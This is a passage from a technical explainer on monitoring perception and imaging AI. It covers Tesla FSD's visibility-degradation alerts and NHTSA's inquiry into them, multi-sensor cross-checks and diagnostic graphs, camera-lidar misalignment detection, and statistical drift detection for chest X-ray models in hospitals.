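| 4 s | 111 m | Hits the vehicle at 49 km/h |
| 3 s | 83 m | Hits it at 86 km/h |
| 2 s | 56 m | Hits it at 100 km/h, before the driver can brake |

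The alert in the last row is correct, so the monitor would pass a test that only checked whether it detected the dust. The collision is still as severe as it would have been without the alert.

Delays at several stages can reduce the time available. Suppose the dust begins to degrade the image 7 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If the monitor waits 2 seconds to rule out a false alarm and the software takes half a second to display the alert, 4.5 seconds remain. Another half second of delay at any stage would mean a collision at 49 km/h.

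The car can also gain time by slowing down as soon as its view gets worse. At 60 km/h, the same driver needs 62 metres to stop instead of 125.

A reaction time of 2.5 seconds also assumes a fairly attentive driver. Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). If a driver took one second longer to notice the new alert, the alert would have to come 5.5 seconds ahead instead of 4.5. NHTSA has asked why Tesla made the change and whether it tested the effect on drivers. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying people with frequent loud alarms, but NHTSA's letter doesn't give Tesla's explanation.

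### What the regulator wants to know

That letter, dated 2 July 2026, contains 24 requests. It amounts to a good list of what an outsider would need to know to judge any input monitor. For each condition in which FSD hands control back to the driver, NHTSA wants the length of these intervals:

| Interval | The danger |
|---|---|
| From the obscurity coming into view to the system recognising it | The car drives on poor pictures and nobody knows |
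| From recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | FSD keeps driving on pictures it has already recognised as poor |
| From first detection to the alert | The software has the information but the driver doesn't |
| From the alert to disengagement | If this is very short, the driver has to take over at once |

The agency also wants to know whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it disengages.

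Another question is which conditions the system cannot recognise. This may be the hardest to answer, because the monitor can't identify those conditions itself. Tesla would have to find them by other means, such as crashes, drivers' interventions or human-labelled recordings, and its labelling has known gaps. A short list of conditions could therefore mean that the monitor has few blind spots or that Tesla has found few of them.

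NHTSA also asks for the data behind two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which are apparently the original and its successor. For each, it requests the threshold and the number of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. Those four counts would give the monitor's sensitivity and specificity on Tesla's test data. NHTSA asks how many of the examples involve fog, glare or dust, since a monitor could score well overall on a test set with hardly any dust. The counts wouldn't show whether the alarms came in time, so they need to be read together with the intervals.

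NHTSA also asks Tesla about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause. Such changes can also make a monitor miss more cases of real poor visibility, so NHTSA asks whether any of them affected the number of misses.

In its letter, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects with its cameras in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer could use these distances to work out how fast a car can safely go in each condition. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. The title doesn't reveal the document's conclusions.

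The letter also covers advertising. NHTSA quotes 15 public claims and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. They include Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's that it "can operate in all conditions". Claims like these matter to the timing problem because a driver who believes them has less reason to watch for fog and may react more slowly to an alert.

### Tesla's position

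Tesla maintains that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. On this view, which fairly describes how an ADAS is supposed to work, the degradation detection system is an extra safeguard for a driver who is already watching the road. But a driver using FSD is mostly supervising, and that includes supervising what the cameras can see. The cameras may see less than the driver does, for example in glare, and the driver would have no obvious sign of this.

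In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that a breakthrough called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the image sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished picture. If so, it could recover detail that image processing discards, but not detail in pixels that the sun has saturated. It also wouldn't restore light that fog or dust blocks before it reaches the lens. So the claim could be largely true of glare, but some degradation would remain. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results, a list of the cars that have the feature and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

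Tesla's broader defence is its overall safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports company figures of one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD engaged, compared with one per 2.1 million miles when people drove Teslas themselves with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. Even if accurate, these figures are averages over all conditions. If only a small share of miles involve fog or blinding sun, FSD could do much worse in those conditions and the average would barely change.

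Outsiders can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first reply secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them and that "nefarious actors" could smear its brand. A later reply has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In a case that the *Washington Post* brought for access to crash records, a federal judge partly sided with Tesla, ruling that its crash narratives and software versions are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the software versions, researchers can't tell which crashes happened before the monitor's update and which happened after.

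### Nine crashes and an unknown denominator

Even if every allegation is correct, the crash reports can't show how often the monitor misses degradation. Suppose one monitor is exposed to dangerous glare or fog 10,000 times and gives a timely alert in all but 100 cases, while another is exposed 200 times and also misses 100. If nine of each monitor's misses end in a crash, the two sets of crash reports will look the same, even though the first monitor has a sensitivity of 99% and the second 50%.

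When the system alerts the driver in time, there is usually no crash to report. Most missed detections don't lead to a crash either, because the road happens to be clear or the driver brakes anyway. The number of FSD miles, which NHTSA has requested by month, wouldn't be enough to judge how well the system works without the share driven in poor visibility.

Crash reports can still show that a type of failure occurs and reveal its pattern. For example, they show that the monitor failed in ordinary glare and dust, not only in freak conditions. But a crash in fog doesn't prove that fog caused it. The driver may have been distracted, or FSD might have missed the same vehicle in clear air. Investigators need the recordings and software logs from each car to tell these causes apart.

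### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA granted a partial extension, giving Tesla until 23 September to answer the question about reducing false detections (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as active in October, and no recall, closure or final finding appears to have followed by December. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November. The release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) list better speed handling in bad weather, which could help if the car slows down sooner, but they include no measurements of this.

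Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case. The agency can then push for a recall or close the case. It recently closed an investigation of another Tesla function, which lets owners move a parked car by phone. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* reports that Tesla had released six software updates to improve detection of blocked cameras, and others to reduce missed blockages in wet and snowy weather. NHTSA cited the small number of incidents and their low severity, but Electrek notes that the agency expressly did not rule out a safety defect.

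## Cross-checks between sensors and between frames

A monitor that receives only a camera's images can check them only by how they look, but a second sensor adds a different kind of evidence. If the radar indicates a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and the camera shows an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, even if the image is sharp and neither sensor has raised a fault code. This check requires more than one kind of sensor, so Tesla gave it up when it removed radar from its cars.

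### Two sensors or three

Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar all cover the road ahead, and software compares their reports in pairs:

| Faulty sensor | Camera and radar | Camera and lidar | Radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Radar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Lidar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

Every row has a different pattern, so the software can identify the faulty sensor if at most one has failed. If the camera and the radar both miss the pedestrian, they agree with each other and disagree with the lidar. A faulty lidar produces the same pattern, so the software would wrongly treat the lidar's detection as false.

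With only two sensors, a comparison can detect a fault but can't identify which sensor has it, because a faulty camera and a faulty lidar produce the same disagreement.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a cross-check between camera and lidar. Their function monitor uses the car's speed and steering angle to set a region of interest around the car. It then compares the class, size and distance of the objects that the two detectors report inside that region, and outputs only "consistent" or "inconsistent".

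The team tested the monitor in a laboratory on a parked one-eighth-scale model car, using three still scenes. When only the lidar detected a wooden dummy inside the region, the monitor reported an inconsistency. It correctly reported consistency when the dummy stood outside the region and when both sensors detected a traffic light. These tests confirm that the logic works as designed, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate.

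The two channels were also only partly independent. Both used the same small object detector, YOLO Nano, so they could easily miss the same objects. The distances in both lists seem to have come from the lidar, in which case a distance error would appear in both and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The monitor also treated two empty lists as consistent, so it would raise no alarm if both channels missed a pedestrian.

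### Diagnostic graphs

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this reasoning to any number of components. It starts from a list of failure modes, which are specific ways a component can fail, such as the camera's detector missing an object. Each diagnostic test passes or fails, and a diagnostic graph links it to the failure modes it checks, called its scope. The graph can also include known relations, for example that a detector must be at fault if its output is wrong. The three-sensor case has three failure modes and three tests, and each test is linked to two of the failure modes.

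Fault detection means deciding whether anything is wrong, and fault identification means deciding which failure modes are active. Identification matters because some faults are more dangerous than others. For example, missing a pedestrian directly in front of the vehicle is more dangerous than losing track of a car on the far side of a divided motorway.

Diagnosability measures how many faults the tests can untangle. A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every active failure mode correctly, as long as no more than κ of them are active. For this to hold, two different sets of up to κ faults must never produce the same results. If each test compares two components and is reliable unless both are faulty, one of the conditions is

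κ ≤ (N − 1) / 2

where N is the number of failure modes. With one failure mode per sensor, this gives zero for two sensors and one for three, as in the pairwise case. Locating two simultaneous faults takes at least five sensors.

The guarantee depends heavily on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues calculated it for the obstacle detection in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. If a test always fails when anything in its scope is wrong, the system can identify up to five active failure modes. If a test may pass only when everything in its scope is wrong, the number drops to three. If a test may pass whenever anything in its scope is wrong, the number is zero. Five is too optimistic, because real comparisons can pass when two detectors miss the same object.

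### Three ways to find the fault

The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. If the camera disagrees with both the radar and the lidar, a camera fault alone explains both failures, so the method identifies the camera as faulty.

The probabilistic method allows for tests that miss faults or raise false alarms. It calculates the chance that a test passes as

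P(pass) = Π (1 − d(i))^f(i) × (1 − a(i))^(1 − f(i))

Here f(i) is 1 if failure mode i is active and 0 if it isn't, d(i) is the chance that the test detects it, and a(i) is the chance of a false alarm. The method combines these probabilities with how common each fault is and picks the most likely explanation.

Suppose d is 90%, a is 5% and each of the three sensors is faulty 1% of the time. Suppose also that the camera disagrees with both other sensors, which agree with each other. There is then about a 46% chance that only the camera is faulty, and about a 53% chance that nothing is wrong and both failed tests were false alarms. The probabilistic method would therefore raise no alarm. If camera faults were twice as common, it would identify the camera as faulty.

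The formula underestimates how often a test passes when two detectors make the same mistake. With these numbers, it gives a pass rate of 90% if both sensors are healthy, 9.5% if one is faulty and 1% if both are. But if both detectors miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree, so the test would probably pass.

The third method trains a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links of a graph. The network predicts which failure modes are active, using the test results and how often each fault occurred in the training data.

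### Results in a simulator

Antonante and colleagues tried all three methods on Apollo in a driving simulator, which supplied the ground truth. The scenes included an overturned lorry, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and two turkeys on the road. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the camera, the radar, the lidar and the fusion software that combines them. For each pair of outputs, they checked whether the number of objects matched, whether matched objects were less than 2.5 metres apart and whether their classes agreed.

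The team also tried two simple rules. One blames both sides of every failed test. The other always blames the less reliable side, ranking the radar first, then the fusion software, the lidar and the camera. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, using tests from a single moment or from two consecutive moments:

| Method | Identification, one moment | Identification, two moments | Detection, one moment | Detection, two moments |
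|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame both sides | 84.8 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Blame the less reliable side | 92.4 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 85.3 |
| Deterministic | 91.1 | 89.3 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| Probabilistic | 93.3 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Learned (GraphSAGE network) | 92.8 | 92.7 | 76.7 | 79.1 |

The probabilistic method was the best at identifying faults but among the worst at detecting them, because it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues recommend it for identification and consider a simple rule sufficient for detection.

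The probabilistic method was only slightly better at identifying failures than always blaming the less reliable side. The single-moment test set had 165 samples with 16 failure modes each, or 2,640 judgements. The probabilistic method got 2,463 right, and the simpler rule got 2,439 right. Both scores are high partly because many of the failure modes were inactive. The probabilistic method's reported recall was 67%, so it missed about a third of the active failure modes.

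In another scene, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera didn't, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second (30 km/h), the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. If its speed was constant, the car was about 60 metres from the deer when the alarm came. That distance would be too short at 100 km/h, because with the same brakes the car would need 64 metres to stop even if it braked at once.

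The alarm then stopped because the deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, and for a few metres neither the lidar nor the camera detected it. Both sensors' outputs showed a clear road, so no test failed. The alarm resumed when the radar detected the deer again.

### Changes from one frame to the next

A system can also compare a sensor's current readings with its recent ones. Suppose a car drives at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian 40 metres away. A tenth of a second later, a stationary pedestrian should be 38.5 metres away. If the detector reports 31 metres, the pedestrian would have to be running towards the car at 75 metres per second, so at least one of the two positions is wrong. An object that vanishes from the middle of the picture is also suspicious, unless something has moved in front of it.

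Antonante and colleagues describe a rule for checking an object's class across frames. If a detector is more than 70% confident that an object is a cyclist, it should remain at least 60% confident in each of the next five frames. Their own tests compared two moments, checking whether each obstacle was where its speed should have taken it. These tests raised the best method's precision on faulty outputs from about 90% to 97%, but the deterministic method became worse at identifying faults.

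When two sensors disagree, predictions from earlier frames could also help show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes this as an optional extension. A small model predicts the current scene from earlier ones and the car's own motion. If the camera data differs from the radar data and is also further from the prediction, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

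The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) switches to a degraded mode if one measurement strays too far from its predicted value. If its satellite and lidar positions both stray past a higher limit at the same time, the car makes an emergency stop because it no longer has a reliable position estimate.

These checks work best for sudden faults. If haze on a camera keeps it from ever detecting a pedestrian, no object disappears between frames for the check to flag. A monitor could instead record how far away objects are when the camera first detects them. If that distance falls from 60 metres to 30 for pedestrians on open roads, the camera may be losing range.

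### Lost alignment between camera and lidar

Comparing a camera with a lidar requires knowing exactly where each one points. Possenti and colleagues list vibration as one cause of lost alignment, since it can shift sensors relative to each other. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) warns that a system using an outdated alignment carries the error into every comparison between the two sensors, with no sign of it.

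Comparing objects is too crude to detect such an error. A camera would have to turn by about 3.6 degrees before an object 40 metres away appeared to move by the 2.5 metres that Antonante and colleagues allow. A more sensitive check is to project the lidar's points onto the camera image and see whether they line up with the edges of cars, poles and buildings.

Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, trained a small network to detect misalignment between a camera and a lidar. One half of the network processes the picture and the other the lidar points. Training makes their outputs similar when the sensors are aligned and different when they aren't, and a classifier then labels the sensors aligned or misaligned. The team tested the network on KITTI recordings in which they had artificially changed the alignment. It detected 98% of rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree, the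 smallest tested, and 98% of shifts in position of 4 to 10 centimetres. It raised no false alarms, whereas more than a fifth of an earlier method's alarms were false in the rotation test.

The smallest error in the test was half a degree, so the network might also detect smaller ones. But its training data counted rotations of up to 0.3 degrees as aligned, and a 0.3-degree rotation shifts the apparent position of an object 100 metres away by about half a metre. The healthy test cases had errors of at most 0.1 degrees, so the lack of false alarms doesn't show how the network would classify a car with an error close to 0.3 degrees.

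A mismatch between the two sensors also doesn't show which one has moved. If the lidar turns three degrees to the left, its points shift against the picture just as they would if the camera had turned three degrees to the right. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) points out that automatic correction methods generally adjust the lidar data. If the camera moved, this adds an error to lidar data that was correct. A workshop can determine which sensor moved by using a target in a known position.

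*FlowCalib* tries to detect a misaligned lidar on the road, using only the lidar's own data. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and walls should appear to move straight backward. If the lidar has turned by one degree, they also appear to drift sideways by about 1.7 centimetres for every metre driven. A neural network learned to recognise such patterns in nuScenes, another public set of driving recordings.

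The network detected 80% of alignment errors between 0.5 and 1 degree and 90% of those between 2 and 5 degrees, but it also raised false alarms on 26% of aligned samples. When the lidar was tilted only up or down, the network detected 25% of the errors, so it flagged tilted lidars no more often than healthy ones. The researchers also used the dataset's human labels to remove moving objects, which a car on the road would have to do by itself.

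### Faults with a common cause

In a common-cause failure, one cause impairs several sensors or checks at once. Fog can impair both a camera and a lidar, and two detectors trained on similar pictures can give the same wrong label to the same object.

This also undermines the rule that two sensors outvote one. Suppose each of three sensors fails independently 1% of the time. If the camera and the lidar agree and the radar doesn't, the radar is at fault in about 99% of cases. Now suppose that fog also makes the camera and the lidar miss the same objects 1% of the time. The radar is then at fault in only about half of these disagreements. In the other half, it is the only sensor working correctly, and majority voting discards its reading.

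A cause that degrades two sensors at once isn't always dangerous. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes experiments that added artificial faults to Apollo's sensor data and counted safety violations. Mist on both camera and lidar led to an average of 0.2 violations, while rain on both led to 38.7. The artificial mist may have been too thin to matter, so the low count isn't evidence that real fog is harmless.

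### Differences that aren't faults

Healthy sensors often disagree as well. A radar may detect a metal drain cover that a camera correctly doesn't flag, and a camera may recognise a person in a bus advertisement where the lidar detects only a flat panel. Ferreira and colleagues note that a simple laser signal doesn't contain enough information to tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a disagreement about an object's class doesn't necessarily indicate a fault.

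Timing causes differences too. If a car drives at 30 metres per second and one sensor's data are 50 milliseconds older than the other's, a parked car ahead appears 1.5 metres closer in the newer data. Software can correct for this if it has precise times for both measurements.

Engineers can prevent many of these false alarms by comparing only the area that both sensors cover and by tolerating small differences, but each allowance lets some real faults go undetected. Antonante and colleagues restricted their tests to shared fields of view, so their monitor stopped raising an alarm when the deer left the radar's view. They suggest that a better test could predict that the deer was still there.

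### Slow decline and hidden weakness

A slow decline can shift a cross-check's standard for how much disagreement is normal, just as a slowly growing film shifts a camera monitor's reference picture. Suppose film on the windscreen reduces a camera's detection range by 1% a month compared with the radar's. If an alarm is set to trigger at a 5% change from the previous month, it will never go off, although the camera loses 21% of its range in two years. Automatic alignment has the same problem if it accepts errors of up to 0.3 degrees and then treats the new position as correct, because three 0.3-degree shifts in the same direction add up to 0.9 degrees. Comparison with a fixed reference would reveal both changes.

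Sensor fusion can also hide a weak sensor. In the fault experiments on Apollo, changing the camera image's brightness caused an average of 0.5 safety violations. Faulty lines in the lidar data caused 51, and electromagnetic interference with the lidar caused 87.4. The software probably relied mostly on the lidar, although the artificial camera faults may have been milder. If the software did rely mostly on the lidar, a car could drive safely for months with a poor camera until something impaired the lidar.

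Suppose fusion keeps every pedestrian that either sensor detects, and the two sensors miss pedestrians independently. Heavy rain affects only the lidar in this example:

| | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Sensors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera, dry | 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| Hazed camera, dry | 30% | 1% | 0.3% | 30% |
| Clean camera, heavy rain | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
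| Hazed camera, heavy rain | 30% | 50% | 15% | 50% |

With a hazed camera, the fused system still finds 99.7% of pedestrians in dry weather, so its output gives little sign of trouble. However, the rate at which the sensors disagree rises from 2% to 30%. In heavy rain, the haze raises the share of pedestrians the system misses from 0.5% to 15%, but the disagreement rate is 50% with or without it. Monitoring the disagreement rate could therefore reveal the haze in dry weather but not in heavy rain.

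## Statistical monitoring for drift in hospitals and fleets

More frequent disagreement between a camera and a lidar can indicate a fault that no single disagreement would reveal. Similarly, hospitals can monitor models that analyze scans by looking at many cases together to detect drift. Drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs compared with a reference period.

The hospital chooses a reference period when it knows the model worked well, such as the three months after a successful validation. Software then reduces each image, or the model's output for it, to a few numbers. It compares every new batch, such as one week's scans, with the reference and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. The monitoring doesn't require knowing which patients are ill, so it takes little effort and can run every day.

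### Comparing two batches of images

The simplest comparison is between averages, but averages can hide a change. If half the images become too dark and half too bright, the average brightness stays the same. A two-sample test can avoid this by comparing whole distributions. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is based on how similar pairs of images are:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

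Here a and a′ are two reference images, b and b′ are two new ones, and k is a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. If nothing has changed, new images resemble the reference images as much as they resemble each other, and MMD² is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference set, 0.60 within the new batch and 0.50 between the two, MMD² is 0.20.

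To judge whether 0.20 is large, the software pools the two batches, splits the images at random into two groups and recalculates the figure, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give at least 0.20. If a hospital treats any p-value below 0.05 as an alarm, about one test in 20 will give a false alarm when nothing has changed, or two or three a year with weekly tests.

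The result also depends on how the software summarises the images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods on several datasets and kinds of change. Two-sample tests did best when an already trained classifier first reduced each image to a few numbers.

### Adding up small changes

A test that judges each batch on its own can miss a small change that persists. The CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) carries evidence over from one batch to the next. It belongs to statistical process control, a set of methods from manufacturing. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, cites a proposal to use these methods for medical AI. The chart keeps a running total S:

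S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the value for batch t, m is the average in the reference period, and k is an allowance for normal variation. (This k is unrelated to the similarity score in the MMD formula.) The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. S can't fall below zero, so a long run of low values doesn't delay the detection of a later rise. A second chart with the signs reversed detects falls.

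Suppose a hospital charts the weekly average of a model's scores. In the reference period, this average had a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 2. Then a software update on the scanner raises it to 32, a shift of one standard deviation. The hospital measures each weekly average in standard deviations from the reference mean, so m is 0, and it uses k = 0.5 and h = 5. If the next four values are 1.4, 0.3, 1.8 and 0.9, the total goes to 0.9, 0.7, 2.0 and 2.4. It grows by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 a week on average, so it takes about ten weeks to reach 5.

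An alarm that only reacts to a single week above three standard deviations would take much longer to detect the same shift. The table gives the average number of batches until an alarm, assuming that batches are independent and vary in a bell curve:

| Shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Single batch above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | About 930 | 741 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 161 |
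| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

The CUSUM chart detects small shifts faster and raises fewer false alarms, while the simpler rule detects very large shifts slightly faster. Ten weeks is still a long time to use a model with the wrong threshold. Daily batches wouldn't shorten the delay to ten days, because a daily average includes a seventh as many patients and varies more, so the same shift would be only about 0.4 standard deviations.

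### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Ontario, Canada, between January 2016 and December 2020. The team monitored a classifier that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They measured its performance against the same 14 findings, which software extracted from the radiologists' written reports.

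They compared three ways of detecting drift without those answers, all using an MMD test. The image-based method used an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. The output-based method used only the classifier's 14 outputs. The combined method joined the two sets of numbers.

In March 2020, COVID-19 caused a natural drift in the X-rays. Hazy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. The team repeatedly compared 500 recent X-rays with 500 older ones, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. The combined method detected both the start and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

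For the synthetic drifts, the team drew two sets of 4,000 X-rays and replaced between 5% and 50% of the second set with patients from one group. The combined method detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% addition of patients over 65. Part of this gap may come from the groups' initial sizes. Young adults made up 6% of all patients, so the 5% addition nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. People over 65 already made up 62%, so the 30% addition raised their share only to 73%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the method was better at detecting extra inpatients, who made up 57% of all patients, than extra outpatients, who made up 19%. The output-based method was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, so a hospital could get most of the benefit by storing the model's scores.

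Detection depended strongly on sample size. When the team added male patients, the p-value for 4,000 X-rays fell below 0.05 at a 40% addition, but for 500 X-rays it never fell below 0.1. Trillium's X-rays in the study average about 130 a day, so collecting 4,000 would take a month. A clinic that takes 20 a day would need more than six months. COVID-19 was detectable with 500 X-rays, presumably because it changed the images far more than a shift in the ratio of men to women does.

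The study offers little direct evidence about failing equipment. Kore and colleagues kept only X-rays from the ten most common devices, about 98% of the total, and their synthetic drifts changed the mix of patients and diseases but not the quality of the images.

### Why performance can stay level

Kore and colleagues conclude that monitoring performance alone is a poor way to detect drift. The drift it misses is sometimes harmless. If a model reads X-rays of young and old patients equally well, a change in the proportion of each alters the inputs without making the model perform worse. A drift alarm can therefore be correct about the data even when performance has not fallen.

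In other cases, performance declines while the overall figure stays level. Averaging is one cause, since a model can get better at one finding and worse at another. In the synthetic drifts between hospital sites, the aggregate measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more. Monitoring each finding separately is more sensitive, but the results are noisy and staff have many more curves to check. AUC can also stay constant when all the model's scores shift, as the mammography case showed.

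The choice of test cases is another cause. A model might raise false alarms for 8% of men and 20% of women. If 90% of a hospital's patients are men, and it checks 90 men and 10 women each month, it measures a false-alarm rate of 9.2%. If the patient population then changes to 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still finds 9.2% because its sample has the same mix of men and women as before. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue that a drift alarm should prompt a hospital to update its sample.

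The labels can drift along with the images. Software that extracts diagnoses from doctors' notes may become less accurate when the patients or the style of the notes change. The measured performance is then either too high or too low.

### Several signals in one score

An earlier system combined more kinds of data. Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, monitored the information stored with each X-ray (such as the patient's age, the scanner's maker and the exposure), the appearance of the image, and the model's outputs. The software compares each feature with the reference, using one statistical test for numbers and another for categories. It then puts the results on a common scale and adds them up:

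score = Σ weight(i) × (result(i) − mean(i)) / standard deviation(i)

The mean and standard deviation come from the reference period. Features get larger weights if their changes correlated with changes in the model's performance in earlier data. In this system, a lower score means more drift.

The team tested it on X-rays from a Spanish hospital and introduced all the drifts itself. In one experiment, it simulated a broken filter that let side views reach a model trained only on frontal ones. The model's AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the drift score fell to about −4. When the model received only side views, they fell to about 0.75 and −8. In another experiment, the team fed in X-rays of children, and the drift score fell more sharply than performance did. Soin and colleagues consider this desirable because regulators don't usually clear such models for children.

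The score matched performance most closely in an experiment with deliberately difficult cases. The team had also used difficult cases from the previous year to set the weights, so the experiment partly tested what the team had tuned the system to detect.

In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) then tested a revised version, MMC+, on real drift. They used all 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021, with the last three months of 2019 as the reference. A higher MMC+ score means more drift, and the team's method for setting a limit in advance produced a limit of 10. The score rose rapidly from mid-March 2020 and never returned to its old level.

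The system raised no false alarms before Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, but it was slow to respond to so drastic a change. It compared 30-day windows, which at first contained mostly older X-rays, and the counts of missed windows imply that the score passed 10 only about 27 days after the declaration.

The table gives the share of windows in which the model's AUC stayed within its normal range, three standard deviations either side of the reference average:

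| Finding | Drift score below 10 | Drift score 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 85% | 81% |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 100% | 100% |

Leaving the normal range didn't always mean getting worse, since the model became much worse at detecting enlarged hearts but better at detecting lung opacity. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific indicator of changed performance. Even the sensitivity is uncertain, because all the windows after the alarm come from the same pandemic, and consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days.

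The Massachusetts system compared every window with late 2019, whereas the Ontario test moved both of its periods forward. The moving comparison could detect the end of the first wave, but moving references might miss a slow decline. The fixed comparison avoids this problem, but its drift measure stayed above the limit after March 2020, so the system might have missed a scanner fault in 2021. A hospital could run both comparisons and choose a new fixed reference once it has checked the model on the new patients.

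### FAMOS in two British hospital trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026), Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues studied a platform that monitors purchased AI products at several hospitals. The X-rays stay at each hospital, and only summary figures go to a central dashboard. The team ran 898 past X-rays from one National Health Service (NHS) trust and 564 from another through two commercial products. Results appeared on the dashboard after 20 seconds on average. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

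To check the inputs, the software reduced each image to 27 numbers and measured how far it lay from the average image. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust, or 9%. The team largely determined this figure in advance by setting the limit slightly above the value that the most unusual 10% of images exceed. The paper attributes 90% of the flagged images to real quality problems, but its breakdown covers only 66 of the 78, or 85%. Poor positioning was the most common problem (43 images), followed by implants or medical devices (16) and image artefacts (12). The paper doesn't report how many of the 820 unflagged images had such problems, so the check's sensitivity is unknown.

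For the outputs, the team used a version of CUSUM that adjusts for age and sex. From these, a statistical model estimates the chance p that the product will report a given finding. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds

ln(2) − ln(1 + p) if the product reports the finding, and −ln(1 + p) if it doesn't.

When the expected chance of a finding is 10%, a reported finding adds 0.60 and an unreported one subtracts 0.10. When the chance is 40%, a reported finding adds 0.36 and an unreported one subtracts 0.34. A positive result therefore counts for less in an elderly patient who was likely to have one, and a month with more elderly patients is less likely to look like a fault in the product.

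The charts gave four signals. One product reported a type of lung opacity too often and two findings in the aorta too rarely, and the other reported masses in the middle of the chest too often. Neither vendor updated its software during the study. The team gave each chart a 5% chance of a false alarm and didn't correct for the number of charts. If each product had two charts for each of 20 findings, chance alone would produce about four signals.

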